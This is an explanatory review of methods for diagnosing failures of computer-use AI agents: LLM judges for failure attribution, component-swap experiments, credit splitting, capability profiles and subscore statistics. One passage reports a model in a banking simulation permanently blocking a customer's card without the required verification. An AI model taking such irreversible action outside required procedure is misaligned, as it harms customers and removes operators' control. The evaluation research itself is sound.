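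*OSWorld-Pro* uses an LLM judge to score subgoals because LLM judges are cheaper than people. But LLM judges often misidentify the error that caused a run to fail.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested judges on 311 runs of a text game. Each run had 30 steps, and the benchmark's creators had inserted an error into one of them. GPT-4.1 identified the exact step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. All three did far better than guessing, but an evaluator who relied on them would look at the wrong step in about four runs out of ten.

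The judges also depended heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it, the judges' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 points. A judge will probably do much worse with an agent that records only its actions.

Inserted errors can also make a judge look better than it is. A simple word-based classifier that read one step at a time found the error in all 311 runs, so the wording must have revealed it. Models trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning text after the error, because they had learned that the error came where the reasoning stopped.

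On 55 failures that agents had produced on their own, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty step 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the word-based classifier. These failures came mostly from text-based agents, and long runs on a screen may well be harder to diagnose.

Exact matching may be too harsh when the judge names the step right after the error. *CUADebug* (2026), which compares judges with human labels on computer-use failures, therefore also gives credit for an answer within two steps of the correct one. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a similar tolerance for multi-agent systems.

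Using several judges helps to identify difficult runs. For *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each identified the decisive step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, two agreed on 346, and people reviewed the other 384. This cuts the manual work by about three-quarters, but judges can agree on a wrong answer. People should also check a random sample of the unanimous runs, as Dong and colleagues did with 30 of theirs.

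### Why a label is weaker than a cause

Even careful labelers can mistake a late symptom for the cause. In the failed runs that Hu and colleagues studied, the error became evident a median of 17 steps after it happened. In 60% of the runs where the error became evident at all, it did so only at the final step.

In one case, an agent had to create five events in a shared web calendar and invite people to them. It opened the computer's local calendar instead and created all five events there. Every click landed where the agent intended, but the shared calendar stayed empty. Someone who looked only at the last few screens might conclude that the agent forgot the invitations.

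Labelers may also correctly identify an error that didn't decide the outcome. Hu and colleagues require that the task was still *solvable* before the error, but the agent might have failed anyway. Suppose labelers attribute 30 of 100 failures to grounding. If the agent would have made a fatal planning mistake later in 20 of those runs, perfect grounding would make only the other 10 succeed.

Some labeled errors aren't fatal. Hu and colleagues restarted GPT-5.5 from the point just after the root cause in its own failed runs, without telling it that anything was wrong. In 20.1% of cases, it completed the task in at least one of three attempts.

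The three AppAgent failures also differ in how fully the labelled cause explains them. In the news app, the agent had already finished the task and would have passed if it had stopped one step earlier, so planning is close to a full explanation. When the agent missed "Continue", it still had the whole tip calculation ahead of it and could have failed again. With the unreadable output, software that ignored the stray characters might still have carried out a wrong action.

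## Replacing one part to find what limits an agent

Replacing one part of an agent can test whether the labels on its failed runs identify what limits it. If perfect clicking barely raises the success rate, missed buttons weren't what held the agent back, however often they appear in the failed runs. The replacement can be a better model or a person doing that part's job, but the tasks, starting states, step limit, prompts and other parts have to stay the same.

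Replacing one part of an agent with a perfect version shows the most that improving that part could gain if the rest of the agent stays the same. If the replacement is only somewhat better, the test shows the gain from that particular upgrade, which may be much smaller.

### SeeAct: a person finds the button

SeeAct, a web agent from January 2024, suits this kind of test because it writes down each action before performing it. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, built it on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. GPT-4V receives a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a car-rental site. A separate step must then find that button among the hundreds of elements in the page's code.

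The researchers tried three automatic methods for finding the element. In the best one, a small model shortlisted 50 elements and GPT-4V picked from the list. The researchers compared these methods with a person who read GPT-4V's description and selected the matching element.

On 90 tasks on live websites, the agent completed 46 (51.1%) with human grounding and 34 (37.8%) with the best automatic method. Human grounding therefore removed 12 of the 56 failures, or about a fifth. The agent failed the other 44 tasks even with a person finding every element, so most of the failures had a cause other than grounding.

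On whole live tasks, the gap between human grounding and the best automatic method was 13.3 points. The paper's conclusion gives a larger gap of 20–25%, which seems to refer to single steps on recorded pages. On those, GPT-4V got 62–65% of steps right with human grounding and 33–42% with the best automatic method.

Even that figure may slightly overstate how much grounding limits the agent. If GPT-4V wrote "click the search button" on a page with two of them, a sensible person would pick the one that suited the task. The test would then count a vague plan as a grounding problem.

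Zheng and colleagues also scored the same agents on recorded pages, where an agent has to match one recorded route:

| Grounding | Recorded pages | Recorded pages, one error allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best automatic method | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| Human | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

Scores are far lower on recorded pages because the agent can't take another workable route or correct a mistake. Recorded pages also make grounding seem more important, since human grounding quadrupled success there but raised it by only about a third on live websites. An evaluator who wants to know how much a better part would help users should run the test on live websites.

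### Changing the planner as well

A test that replaces only the grounding can't show whether a better planner would have helped more. For MMBench-GUI, Wang and colleagues replaced the grounding and the planner in turn. The table gives the results on the benchmark's single-app tasks, with a limit of 50 steps.

| Planning | Grounding | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 9.35% |
| GPT-4o | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 26.60% |
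| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.02% |

With GPT-4o as the planner, better grounding raised the success rate by 17.25 points, a 2.8-fold increase. When UI-TARS did the grounding, changing the planner from UI-TARS to GPT-4o added only 3.58 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that grounding is the main bottleneck and that better reasoning adds little once an agent's perception is good enough.

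That is convincing for GPT-4o, which found only 2.87% of the targets in the benchmark's isolated grounding test, so almost any specialist model would have helped it.

The comparison between the two gains is much weaker, because the two replacements didn't improve their parts equally. Grounding accuracy rose from 2.87% to 64.32%, but nobody measured how much better GPT-4o plans than UI-TARS. If the two plan about equally well, swapping them will change little even if planning is important.

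The average also hides large differences between platforms. In the next table, UI-TARS does the grounding throughout and only the planner changes.

| Platform | Tasks | UI-TARS plans | GPT-4o plans | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 145 | 15.86% | 26.21% | +10.35 |
| macOS | 35 | 11.43% | 8.57% | −2.86 |
| Linux | 268 | 29.82% | 22.85% | −6.97 |
| Android | 116 | 31.58% | 42.24% | +10.66 |
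| Web | 155 | 14.19% | 25.81% | +11.62 |

GPT-4o added 10 to 12 points on Windows, Android and the web. The overall gain was small mainly because it lost seven points on Linux, which has the most tasks. With a different mix of platforms, the same experiment would have made planning look much more important.

The loss on Linux may come from dividing the work between models rather than from worse planning by GPT-4o. UI-TARS learned to plan and click as a single model, so it may do better when it isn't taking instructions from another model. Wang and colleagues note in a later version of the study that separate models combined into one agent can have trouble working together. The 3.58 points therefore combine any benefit from better planning with any harm from dividing the work.

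### Newer agents gained less from better grounding

Surfer 2, an agent from H Company, also divides the work. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 decides what to do and describes the target, and a grounding model supplies the coordinates. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (*Surfer 2*, 2025) tried three grounding models with everything else unchanged. The agent completed 60.1% of the tasks with Holo1.5 72B, 58.4% with the smaller Holo1.5 7B, and 56.9% with UI-TARS 7B.

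The researchers say this confirms the importance of accurate grounding, but the evidence is weak. The largest gap, 3.2 points, is about 12 tasks, and each score has a margin of error of about five points. The same agent completed 77.0% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, so there must be many tasks on which it succeeds in some runs and fails in others. H Company also makes the Holo models, so it has some interest in the result.

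Replacing a Holo grounding model with UI-TARS also lowered success on two other benchmarks, from 87.1% to 81.9% on AndroidWorld (phone tasks) and from 97.1% to 94.7% on WebVoyager (web tasks). The WebVoyager difference is the smallest of the three in percentage points but the largest as a share of failures. Switching from UI-TARS to Holo removed about 45% of failures on WebVoyager, compared with 29% on AndroidWorld and 7% on OSWorld. When an agent's success rate is already close to 100%, improving one part can remove a large share of the remaining failures but raise the success rate only slightly.

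*BiGrounder* (November 2026) provides a more reliable comparison. Shi and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the planner and compared Qwen3-VL-4B with the 4-billion-parameter grounding model they had trained from it. With their model, success rose from 40.2% to 42.8% on OSWorld and from 68.9% to 72.4% on AndroidWorld.

These gains are about as small as Surfer 2's, but they are unlikely to be ordinary variation, because each figure is an average of three runs and the standard deviation between runs was below one point. The gains are much smaller than those in isolated tests, where average accuracy over five grounding benchmarks rose by 7.6 points.

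The four grounding experiments look like this side by side:

| Source | Planner | Change in grounding | Success before | Success after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4V | Best automatic method to human | 37.8% | 51.1% | 13.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o to UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 9.35% | 26.60% | 17.25 |
| Andreux and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UI-TARS 7B to Holo1.5 72B | 56.9% | 60.1% | 3.2 |
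| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-4B to BiGrounder-4B | 40.2% | 42.8% | 2.6 |

The results are consistent with one another. If an agent's success rate is its planning score times its grounding score, and planning stays at 0.60, raising grounding from 0.10 to 0.65 adds 33 percentage points, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 3. GPT-4o without help had a grounding score at the bottom of this scale, and the newer experiments started with much higher grounding scores.

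Whether grounding is the bottleneck depends on the agent, the tasks and when the test was run. Grounding was the bottleneck for GPT-4o in 2025, but it probably isn't for most leading models today on ordinary buttons and menus. It could still limit those same models on work that involves placing a cursor between two letters. A team should repeat the test when it changes the model or the kind of work, rather than rely on a published result from the year before.

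### When written guidance changed almost nothing

Replacement tests can also check labels directly. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared agents that use the screen with agents that use typed commands on the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting states and verifiers.

GPT-5.4 was the best screen agent, completing 59.1% of the tasks. The researchers labeled 80 of its failed runs, chosen at random. They attributed 61.3% to workflow execution errors, such as doing steps in the wrong order, missing a confirmation or stopping too early. The other 38.7% were navigation failures, in which the agent couldn't find the right menu or control.

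If those labels correctly identify what the agent lacked, telling it how to do each task should help a lot. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 176 tasks that depend mainly on following the right procedure. One task is to create three audio tracks in the sound editor Audacity and name them Drums, Bass and Synth. The original instruction gave only the desired result, while the guided version added which menu creates a track, how to rename it and how to save.

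Full success went from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is 105 tasks against 106. The average share of checkpoints passed rose from 74.0% to 75.8%.

If 61.3% of the 71 original failures in this group had happened only because the agent didn't know the procedure, guidance would have turned about 44 of them into successes and raised the success rate to about 84%, a gain of about 24 points. With 176 tasks, the result is compatible with a true gain of up to about ten points, but not with one of 24.

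The agent's average time per task fell by 20.7%, so it didn't ignore the guidance. It apparently found shorter routes through tasks it would have completed anyway.

One likely explanation is that "workflow execution" covers both not knowing the steps and failing to carry them out, and written guidance fixes only the first. An agent can know that it has to save the file and still stop before saving, or it can forget which tracks it has already renamed. In a drawing task from the full set, agents used up their allowed steps with most of a four-page diagram unfinished.

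The guidance also named menus and controls, so it should have helped with many navigation failures too. This makes it even less likely that missing knowledge caused most of the failures. The GraceBench results support this, since step-by-step instructions didn't clearly improve success there either.

The experiment tested one model with one kind of written help, so it doesn't show that planning is unimportant. An agent may need a plan that adapts when something unexpected happens. The labeled failures came from all 440 tasks, so the mix of causes may have been different in the 176. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating their labels as separate causes.

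Their work on typed commands had a different outcome. The agents could act only through prepared commands, which the researchers call skills. The best agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 48.2% of the tasks. The researchers attributed 93.8% of 80 failed runs to missing or faulty skills.

They then had Codex compare the skills with what the verifiers checked and repair every gap it found. The original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the checkpoints. With the repaired skills, success rose to 69.3%.

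Here the labeled part was holding the agent back, but fixing it helped less than the label suggested. The repair removed a net 93 of 228 failures, or 41%, far below 93.8%. Even 41% is probably optimistic for new tasks because the repair used information from the verifiers, which is why Zhou and colleagues describe it as an upper bound.

### Dividing the credit between two parts

When two parts improve together, the gain from each depends on which one the evaluator changes first. In this invented example, a team measures all four combinations:

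| | Old planning | Better planning |
|---|---|---|
| Old grounding | 20% | 25% |
| Better grounding | 35% | 60% |

If the team improves grounding first, success rises by 15 points, and better planning then adds 25. If it improves planning first, success rises by only 5 points, and better grounding then adds 35. The total gain is 40 points either way, but the amount credited to each part depends on the order.

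| Order | Credit to grounding | Credit to planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding first | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Planning first | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Average of both orders | 25 | 15 | 40 |

Averaging over the orders gives the Shapley value, a standard solution from game theory. It has the advantage that the credits add up to the total gain. Improving each part separately adds 15 and 5 points, which accounts for 20 of the 40 points. The other 20 appear only when both parts are better, and the average splits them equally.

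Part of this joint gain is expected when a task needs both capabilities. Better grounding alone multiplied the success rate by 1.75 and better planning alone multiplied it by 1.25, so together they would give about 44% if the effects multiplied. The example reaches 60%, which could happen if the better planner also wrote clearer descriptions for the grounding model to follow.

The average helps explain a past improvement, but it is a poor guide to what to do next. A team that can make only one change would gain 15 points from fixing grounding or 5 from fixing planning, rather than the averages of 25 and 15. All four success rates together are a better guide because they show these individual gains and also show that fixing both parts raises success far more than fixing either one alone.

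MMBench-GUI's experiment omits one of the four combinations, UI-TARS as the planner with GPT-4o doing the grounding, so the credits can't be averaged. The published gains of 17.25 and 3.58 points both measure what a part adds when the other part is already in its better form. In the invented example, measuring the gains this way would give grounding 35 points and planning 25, which add up to 60 even though the total improvement is only 40.

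The same problem affects reports that add parts one after another. *IntentCUA* (2026) starts with a computer-use agent that completes 22.73% of its tasks. Letting it look up recordings of how users had worked added 23.7 points. A more selective lookup method, which groups recordings by what the user intended, then added 8.21. The selective method's gain is therefore 8.21 points when compared with the simpler lookup, but nearly 32 when compared with an agent that has no recordings.

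Testing every combination of three parts with two versions each takes 8 sets of runs, and five parts take 32. On long tasks, most teams will have to test only the two or three parts they most suspect of limiting the agent.

### Making the comparison fair

A replacement test often has to detect a difference of a few points, so small changes in the set-up matter. Andreux and colleagues found that minor changes in prompt wording moved accuracy by 5–10%, which is more than the difference between their grounding models on OSWorld. If a team has adjusted its prompts to suit the old part, a better part may look worse until the team adjusts the prompts for that part too.

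*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), a study of tool-calling agents, has a good procedure to copy. When the researchers replaced their agent's planner, they kept the same tasks, random seeds, model, decoding settings, token limits, step budgets and shared prompts. They ran every version three times on each task.

For most benchmarks, a task counted as solved if at least two of the three runs solved it. This makes results steadier but slightly exaggerates differences between agents. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task would score about 65%, and one that succeeds 40% of the time would score about 35%. Averaging the runs avoids this exaggeration.

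The study also calculates confidence intervals from 10,000 random resamples of the tasks, keeping each task's results for the two versions together. Some tasks are easy for both versions and others are hard for both, so ignoring this pairing would treat the shared difficulty as noise and usually give a wider interval than necessary.

Evaluators should also report how many tasks each version solved that the other didn't, as *OntoPlan* (2026) does for a robot planner. Zheng and colleagues report only totals for SeeAct, in which human grounding solved 12 more tasks than the automatic method. The gap would be the same if human grounding solved 12 tasks that the automatic method failed and lost none, or if it gained 27 and lost 15. Chance would produce a gap that large about 0.05% of the time in the first case and about 9% of the time in the second.

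The same applies to the guidance experiment, which had a net gain of one task. Guidance may have changed a single result, or it may have helped the agent complete 20 more tasks while making it fail 19 that it would otherwise have completed. In the second case, the obvious next step would be to find out which guidance caused the failures.

### Agents with no part to swap

These experiments are easiest when separate models handle planning and grounding. Many agents instead use one model that receives a screenshot and returns coordinates. These agents have no separate grounding part to replace, and replacing the whole model changes both planning and grounding.

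Combining the parts can be a good design choice, even though it makes diagnosis harder. In *Prune4Web*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a web agent both as three separate models and as one model that plans, filters the page and selects the element. They judged the single model better suited to web tasks, where these stages depend heavily on one another. An evaluator who split up such an agent would be testing a different and possibly worse one.

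An evaluator can often take over one of an agent's jobs without removing any part of the agent. If the model writes "I will click Save" before giving coordinates, a person or another model can place the click. This only works if the written target is specific and matches what the model was going to do. Some models return coordinates with no explanation, so there is no written target to use.

An evaluator can also supply the planning, as in the guidance experiment. But a written plan is a less complete replacement than a human click, because the model still has to interpret the plan, keep track of its place and decide when to depart from it. If success doesn't improve, the plan may have been poor or the model may have followed it badly. The evaluator can narrow this down by checking whether a person can complete the tasks with the same plan and whether the agent's actions followed it.

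Replacing part of an agent with a person also takes a lot of work, because someone has to watch every step. This was manageable for SeeAct, whose tasks needed at most 18 actions, but on the much longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a person would have to make hundreds of selections for each attempt. It takes less work to correct a single step in a saved run and let the agent continue from there.

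## Checking whether capability scores explain success

Replacing parts of an agent takes so much work that most teams will decide what to fix from capability scores alone. That is reasonable only if the scores explain why some models complete more tasks than others. Sphinx ran the same models on the isolated tests and the full tasks, so its results allow a first check.

### Sphinx's scores and its success rates

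Ran and colleagues tested eight models on the 244 user tasks, giving them text descriptions of the screen. The models are old, so the results are more useful for judging the tests than for judging the models. In the table, planning is the share of tasks on which a model got every continue-or-stop decision right. The scores are from before DeepSeek-V2 repaired badly formatted answers.

| Model | Goals | Planning | Grounding | Malformed actions | Tasks completed |
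|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.9% | 41.8% | 82.7% | 2.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 57.8% | 87.5% | 0.5% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 89.9% | 46.7% | 81.0% | 1.5% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 91.7% | 27.9% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 57.5% | 24.6% | 53.0% | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| Llama3-70B | 89.7% | 47.5% | 26.0% | 33.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 40.4% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 82.8% | 3.3% |
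| Llama3-8B | 84.7% | 18.0% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 2.5% |

The scores separate the four models that completed at least a quarter of the tasks from the four that completed very few. Llama3-70B best shows why a profile of separate scores is useful. It did slightly better than GPT-4-Turbo on goals and planning, and Ran and colleagues note that the Llama 3 models were competitive on general tests such as MMLU and GPQA. But a third of its actions were malformed, a problem that general tests did not reveal. The researchers repaired its output only in the isolated tests, so nobody knows how many more tasks it would have completed with correct formatting.

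Among the four better models, the capability scores explain very little of the difference in success. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4-Turbo on goals, app knowledge, planning, grounding and formatting, but it completed 70 of the 244 tasks to GPT-4-Turbo's 76. That gap is well within noise, since the 95% confidence interval runs from GPT-4o being about 6 percentage points better to its being about 11 points worse. GPT-4o may not have been the worse agent, but it's unlikely to have been as much better as we would expect from its capability scores.

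### Multiplying the scores

A rough calculation shows how big GPT-4o's lead should have been. Suppose, as in the simple model of compounding errors, that failures are independent and the agent never recovers from one. Then

predicted success = goal score × planning score × (grounding score)^4.88

where 4.88 is the average number of actions before the agent should stop. For GPT-4o, this gives

0.917 × 0.578 × 0.875^4.88 ≈ 0.28

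which is almost exactly its success rate. Ran and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their paper supplies all the numbers.

| Model | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 15% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 15% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 9% | 25.0% |

The other three models did about twice as well as predicted, or better. The pattern is similar with screenshots instead of text. GPT-4o completed 8.6% of tasks compared with the predicted 6%, GPT-4o-Mini completed 7.0% compared with 1%, and GPT-4-Turbo completed 5.7% compared with 0.3%.

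Sampling error doesn't explain the gap between predicted and observed success. Allowing for the limited number of test items, the prediction for GPT-4-Turbo with text ranges from about 11% to 18%, while its observed rate has an interval of about 25% to 37%.

A small part of the shortfall comes from treating every task as if it had the average number of actions. Tasks vary in length, and an agent's chance of getting every click right rises more on short tasks than it falls on long ones. If half the tasks had 2 actions and half had 7.76, the average would still be 4.88, but GPT-4-Turbo would get every click right in 46% of tasks instead of 40%. Its predicted success rate would rise only from 15% to 17%.

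Recovery from grounding errors, which the formula doesn't allow for, looks like a better explanation, but it doesn't seem to fit all three models. To reach its observed success rate with its other scores unchanged, GPT-4-Turbo would have had to recover from about 80% of its grounding errors, which is believable. GPT-4o-Mini would have had to recover from about 97% of its own, and GPT-4o from only about 5%. It's hard to see why the smaller model would recover so much more often.

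More likely, the planning score is too low for some models. GPT-4o-Mini made every continue-or-stop decision correctly on only 27.9% of tasks, yet it completed 25.0% of tasks. If that score were accurate, very few of the tasks with correct decisions could have failed for any other reason. The isolated test gives a model one chance to stop, but in a full run it can take an extra step, notice that the work is finished and stop then. Whether it still passes the task depends on the verifier, since only some of Sphinx's checks examine the last page. The agent in the full runs also wrote out its reasoning before each action, which may have helped it recognize when the task was finished.

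The tests also leave out capabilities that the tasks require. They don't measure whether a model can choose the next action, so a model could score well on all of them without knowing which menu to open. Nor do they measure whether it can predict what an action will do. In their survey, Chen and colleagues treat predicting an action's effects as a separate capability and find explicit tests of it in only 5 of 64 benchmarks. Leaving out necessary capabilities should make the formula's predictions too high. For GPT-4o, the errors in the two directions may have canceled out, so its close match is weak evidence that the formula works.

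The formula also doesn't rank the models better than the raw grounding score alone. Across all eight models, the formula's predictions have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the observed success rates, compared with 0.95 for the grounding score. Both correlations mostly reflect the large gap between the two groups of models.

### Benchmarks and full runs as predictors

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, using 15 current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They gave each model two profiles.

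The first set has seven benchmark scores, for abilities such as understanding a task, finding relevant information, reasoning and keeping to a format. The second set has seven in-run scores from about 97 runs per model, in which the model worked as a bank's customer-service agent. These scores cover interpreting the goal, keeping track of the situation, planning, choosing actions, monitoring progress, recovering from errors and knowing when to finish. A run counts towards a score only if the agent had a chance to use that ability.

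The researchers then tried to predict each model's average result on the banking tasks. Predicting Claude Sonnet 5 is easier if Claude Opus 5 is among the examples, so they removed one developer's whole family of models at a time, fitted the predictor to the rest, and tested it on the models they had removed. They measured its skill as

Q² = 1 − Σ(t − t̂)² / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t is a model's actual result, t̂ is the prediction, and t̄ is the average result of the models used to fit the predictor. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the predictor did no better than guessing that average, and a negative score means it did worse. Suppose guessing the average misses two models' results by 10 and 20 points, and the predictor misses them by 5 and 10. Then Q² = 1 − (25 + 100)/(100 + 400) = 0.75.

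| Information used | Q² | Average error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other models | 0 | 8.46 | – |
| Benchmark scores | 0.38 | 6.91 | 0.42 |
| In-run scores | 0.70 | 4.83 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.73 | 4.63 | 0.78 |

The in-run scores predicted results much better than the benchmark scores did. The small further gain from using both isn't dependable, because it relies on a setting that limits how heavily the predictor can weight any one score, and the researchers chose its value after trying several on the same 15 models. When they chose the value using only the models in each training set, the average error was 4.84 points with in-run scores alone and 6.07 with both.

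Benchmark scores can be a misleading guide to a model's in-run score. Guo and colleagues predicted from benchmark scores that Gemini 3.1 Pro would have the highest overall in-run score of the 15 models, but it came second to last, nearly 14 points below the prediction. Bad luck with particular tasks doesn't fully explain this gap. When the researchers split the tasks into two sets and calculated each model's gap from its prediction on each set, the two sets of gaps had a rank correlation of 0.80.

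They also restarted three models from identical points in saved runs. In one of these runs, a customer had reported a stolen card. Gemini permanently blocked the card without the required verification in all three attempts, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 never did.

MiniMax M3 had the best format-following score of the 15 models and the lowest result on six of the seven in-run scores. Across all 15, models with better format-following scores tended to do worse on all seven, most strongly on recovery (correlation −0.75). A team choosing among current models by format score would therefore probably choose badly, even though formatting was what separated the models in Sphinx. These correlations don't mean that teaching a model to follow formats makes it a worse agent. The recovery correlation weakens to −0.42 without the Claude models, which combined modest format scores with good recovery.

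MiniMax M3 also makes the benchmarks look more useful than they are. When Guo and colleagues used benchmark scores to predict the overall in-run score, Q² was 0.37. In their published predictions, about three-quarters of the improvement over guessing came from MiniMax M3, which did badly on several benchmarks and badly in the runs. Leaving it out of the sum reduces Q² to about 0.13. The benchmarks identified one weak model but were little help in predicting the order of the others.

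Benchmarks predicted in-run scores worst for recovery (Q² = 0.18) and knowing when to finish (0.15), and best for choosing actions (0.44). This is consistent with the problem in the Sphinx calculation, where the isolated tests also seemed to measure recovery and knowing when to finish worst.

Some of the advantage of in-run scores comes from calculating them on the same runs as the results they predict. An agent that leaves out a required action gets a zero for the relevant ability and will probably fail the task as well. A fairer test would be to calculate in-run scores on half the tasks and use them to predict results on the other half.

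An automatic AI pipeline labeled 1,439 of the 1,451 runs and an AI assistant settled the other 12, so there are no human labels to check the AI labels against. All the tasks come from one banking simulation, in which agents exchange messages and call tools but never see a screen.

Even a fair prediction wouldn't show that improving an in-run score improves results. Guo and colleagues tested this by restoring saved runs, correcting or damaging a single step, and letting the agent continue. In 12 of the 17 groups of edits, the average result didn't change. Correcting a tool's name turned one failure into a success, but not when the researchers repeated the experiment. The edits involved only 38 cases, and changing one step may not matter in a long conversation. Still, these results give no reason to treat a low in-run score as the cause of failure.

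### The case for a single general factor

If stronger models are better at everything, the separate scores in a capability profile mostly measure the same thing, and a team could run one hard test instead.

The main evidence comes from factor analysis and related methods, which identify a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure is 90% for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and code. Older studies found similar results, with nearly 80% in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) and 65.6% in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities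 in large language models* (2023).

That is a lot of evidence, but the number of factors depends on which models and tests the researchers include. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) describes three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of text). In the study that reported 65.6%, a single factor fitted the data poorly, so the researchers added a narrower one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge.

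These studies also compare models of very different sizes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between comprehension, the largest of the three factors, and the logarithm of the number of parameters. Almost any two tests will correlate across such a wide range of models, as with *StepBench*, but most teams are choosing among a few models of similar strength.

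Suppose, for example, that general ability accounts for 75% of the variance in a score across all models, and a specific skill accounts for the other 25%. Among the models on a team's shortlist, the standard deviation of general ability is only a third as large, while that of the specific skill is unchanged. The variance from general ability falls to 0.75/3² = 0.083, so its share of the total falls to 0.083/(0.083 + 0.25), or 25%, and the specific skill accounts for the other 75%.

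Some results from computer-control tests are clear counterexamples. The two best models on ScreenSpot-Pro were the two worst on CUActSpot, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in-run scores were far lower than its benchmark results suggested. More importantly, a factor describes differences between models, but a team with a broken agent needs to know what to change in that agent. Giving GPT-4o a better grounding model nearly tripled its success rate on MMBench-GUI's single-app tasks without changing its general ability.

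The objection is strongest against written questions about goals and app knowledge, which every reasonably capable model answers well. It is much weaker against tests of grounding, where specialized training and even the choice of coordinates can change a score greatly.

### When a separate score adds information

People in educational testing have had the same argument for decades, because schools and students want subscores, which are separate marks for each part of an exam. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) explains that a subscore isn't worth reporting if it's too unreliable to believe or adds no information beyond the total.

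Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, turned this into a practical criterion. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate a model's true grounding ability, meaning the score it would get on an endless supply of similar items. The evaluator can use either the grounding score or the total test score. The grounding score adds information only if it gives the more accurate estimate.

Accuracy here means the share of squared error that an estimate removes compared with guessing the average, much like Q². When the estimate comes from the subscore, its accuracy equals the subscore's reliability, the proportion of variation in the scores that comes from real differences rather than noise.

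Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, apply the criterion to an exam for primary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects:

| Subject | Accuracy from the subscore | Accuracy from the total | Adds information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
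| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |

For three of the four subjects, the candidate's total is a better guide to ability in the subject than the subject's own mark, because the total contains four times as many questions and the subjects have a lot in common. The exception is mathematics, whose mark is reliable and distinct enough to be worth reporting. One imaginary candidate scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics, well below the average of 19.4, but had a nearly average total. The candidate's estimated true score in mathematics is 13.1 based on the mathematics mark but 18.3 based on the total, so someone using only the total would miss the weakness.

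Sinharay and colleagues also cite a survey of 25 real exams, 16 of which had no subscore that added information. Capability benchmarks may have the same problem, and the evaluations described so far don't report checking for it.

The two requirements, reliability and distinctness, can compensate for each other. Take a test with only two parts, planning and grounding, that are equally reliable and vary equally. If R is the reliability of each part and r is the correlation between the two true abilities, the accuracy of an estimate from the total is

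(1 + r)² / (2 + 2r + 2e), where e = (1 − R)/R

With R = 0.80 and r = 0.90, this comes to 0.84, which is higher than 0.80, so the separate scores add nothing. They would add something if r were below about 0.82. With a reliability of 0.95, they would still add something at a correlation as high as 0.95. High correlations between capabilities therefore don't rule out useful separate scores, because a long enough test can detect small differences.

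Sphinx's scores differ greatly in reliability. After repair, the nine models' goal scores have a variance of about 7.1 squared percentage points, of which sampling error accounts for about 2.3. The reliability is roughly (7.1 − 2.3)/7.1, or 0.68, so about a third of the variation between models is sampling error. The same calculation gives a reliability of about 0.98 for grounding with text.

With so few models, none of these figures is precise. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method does not account for sampling error in its estimates. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, shows how to account for it with standard statistical tests. An exam may have thousands of candidates, but a comparison of agents usually includes only about a dozen, and several may come from the same developer, so a subscore that only just passes should count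 as undecided.

### Predicting success without explaining it

A test can predict success very well and still be useless for diagnosis. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) showed this in July, although its aim was to save money by estimating a model's score on an expensive agent benchmark from 100 short questions taken from 19 ordinary benchmarks.

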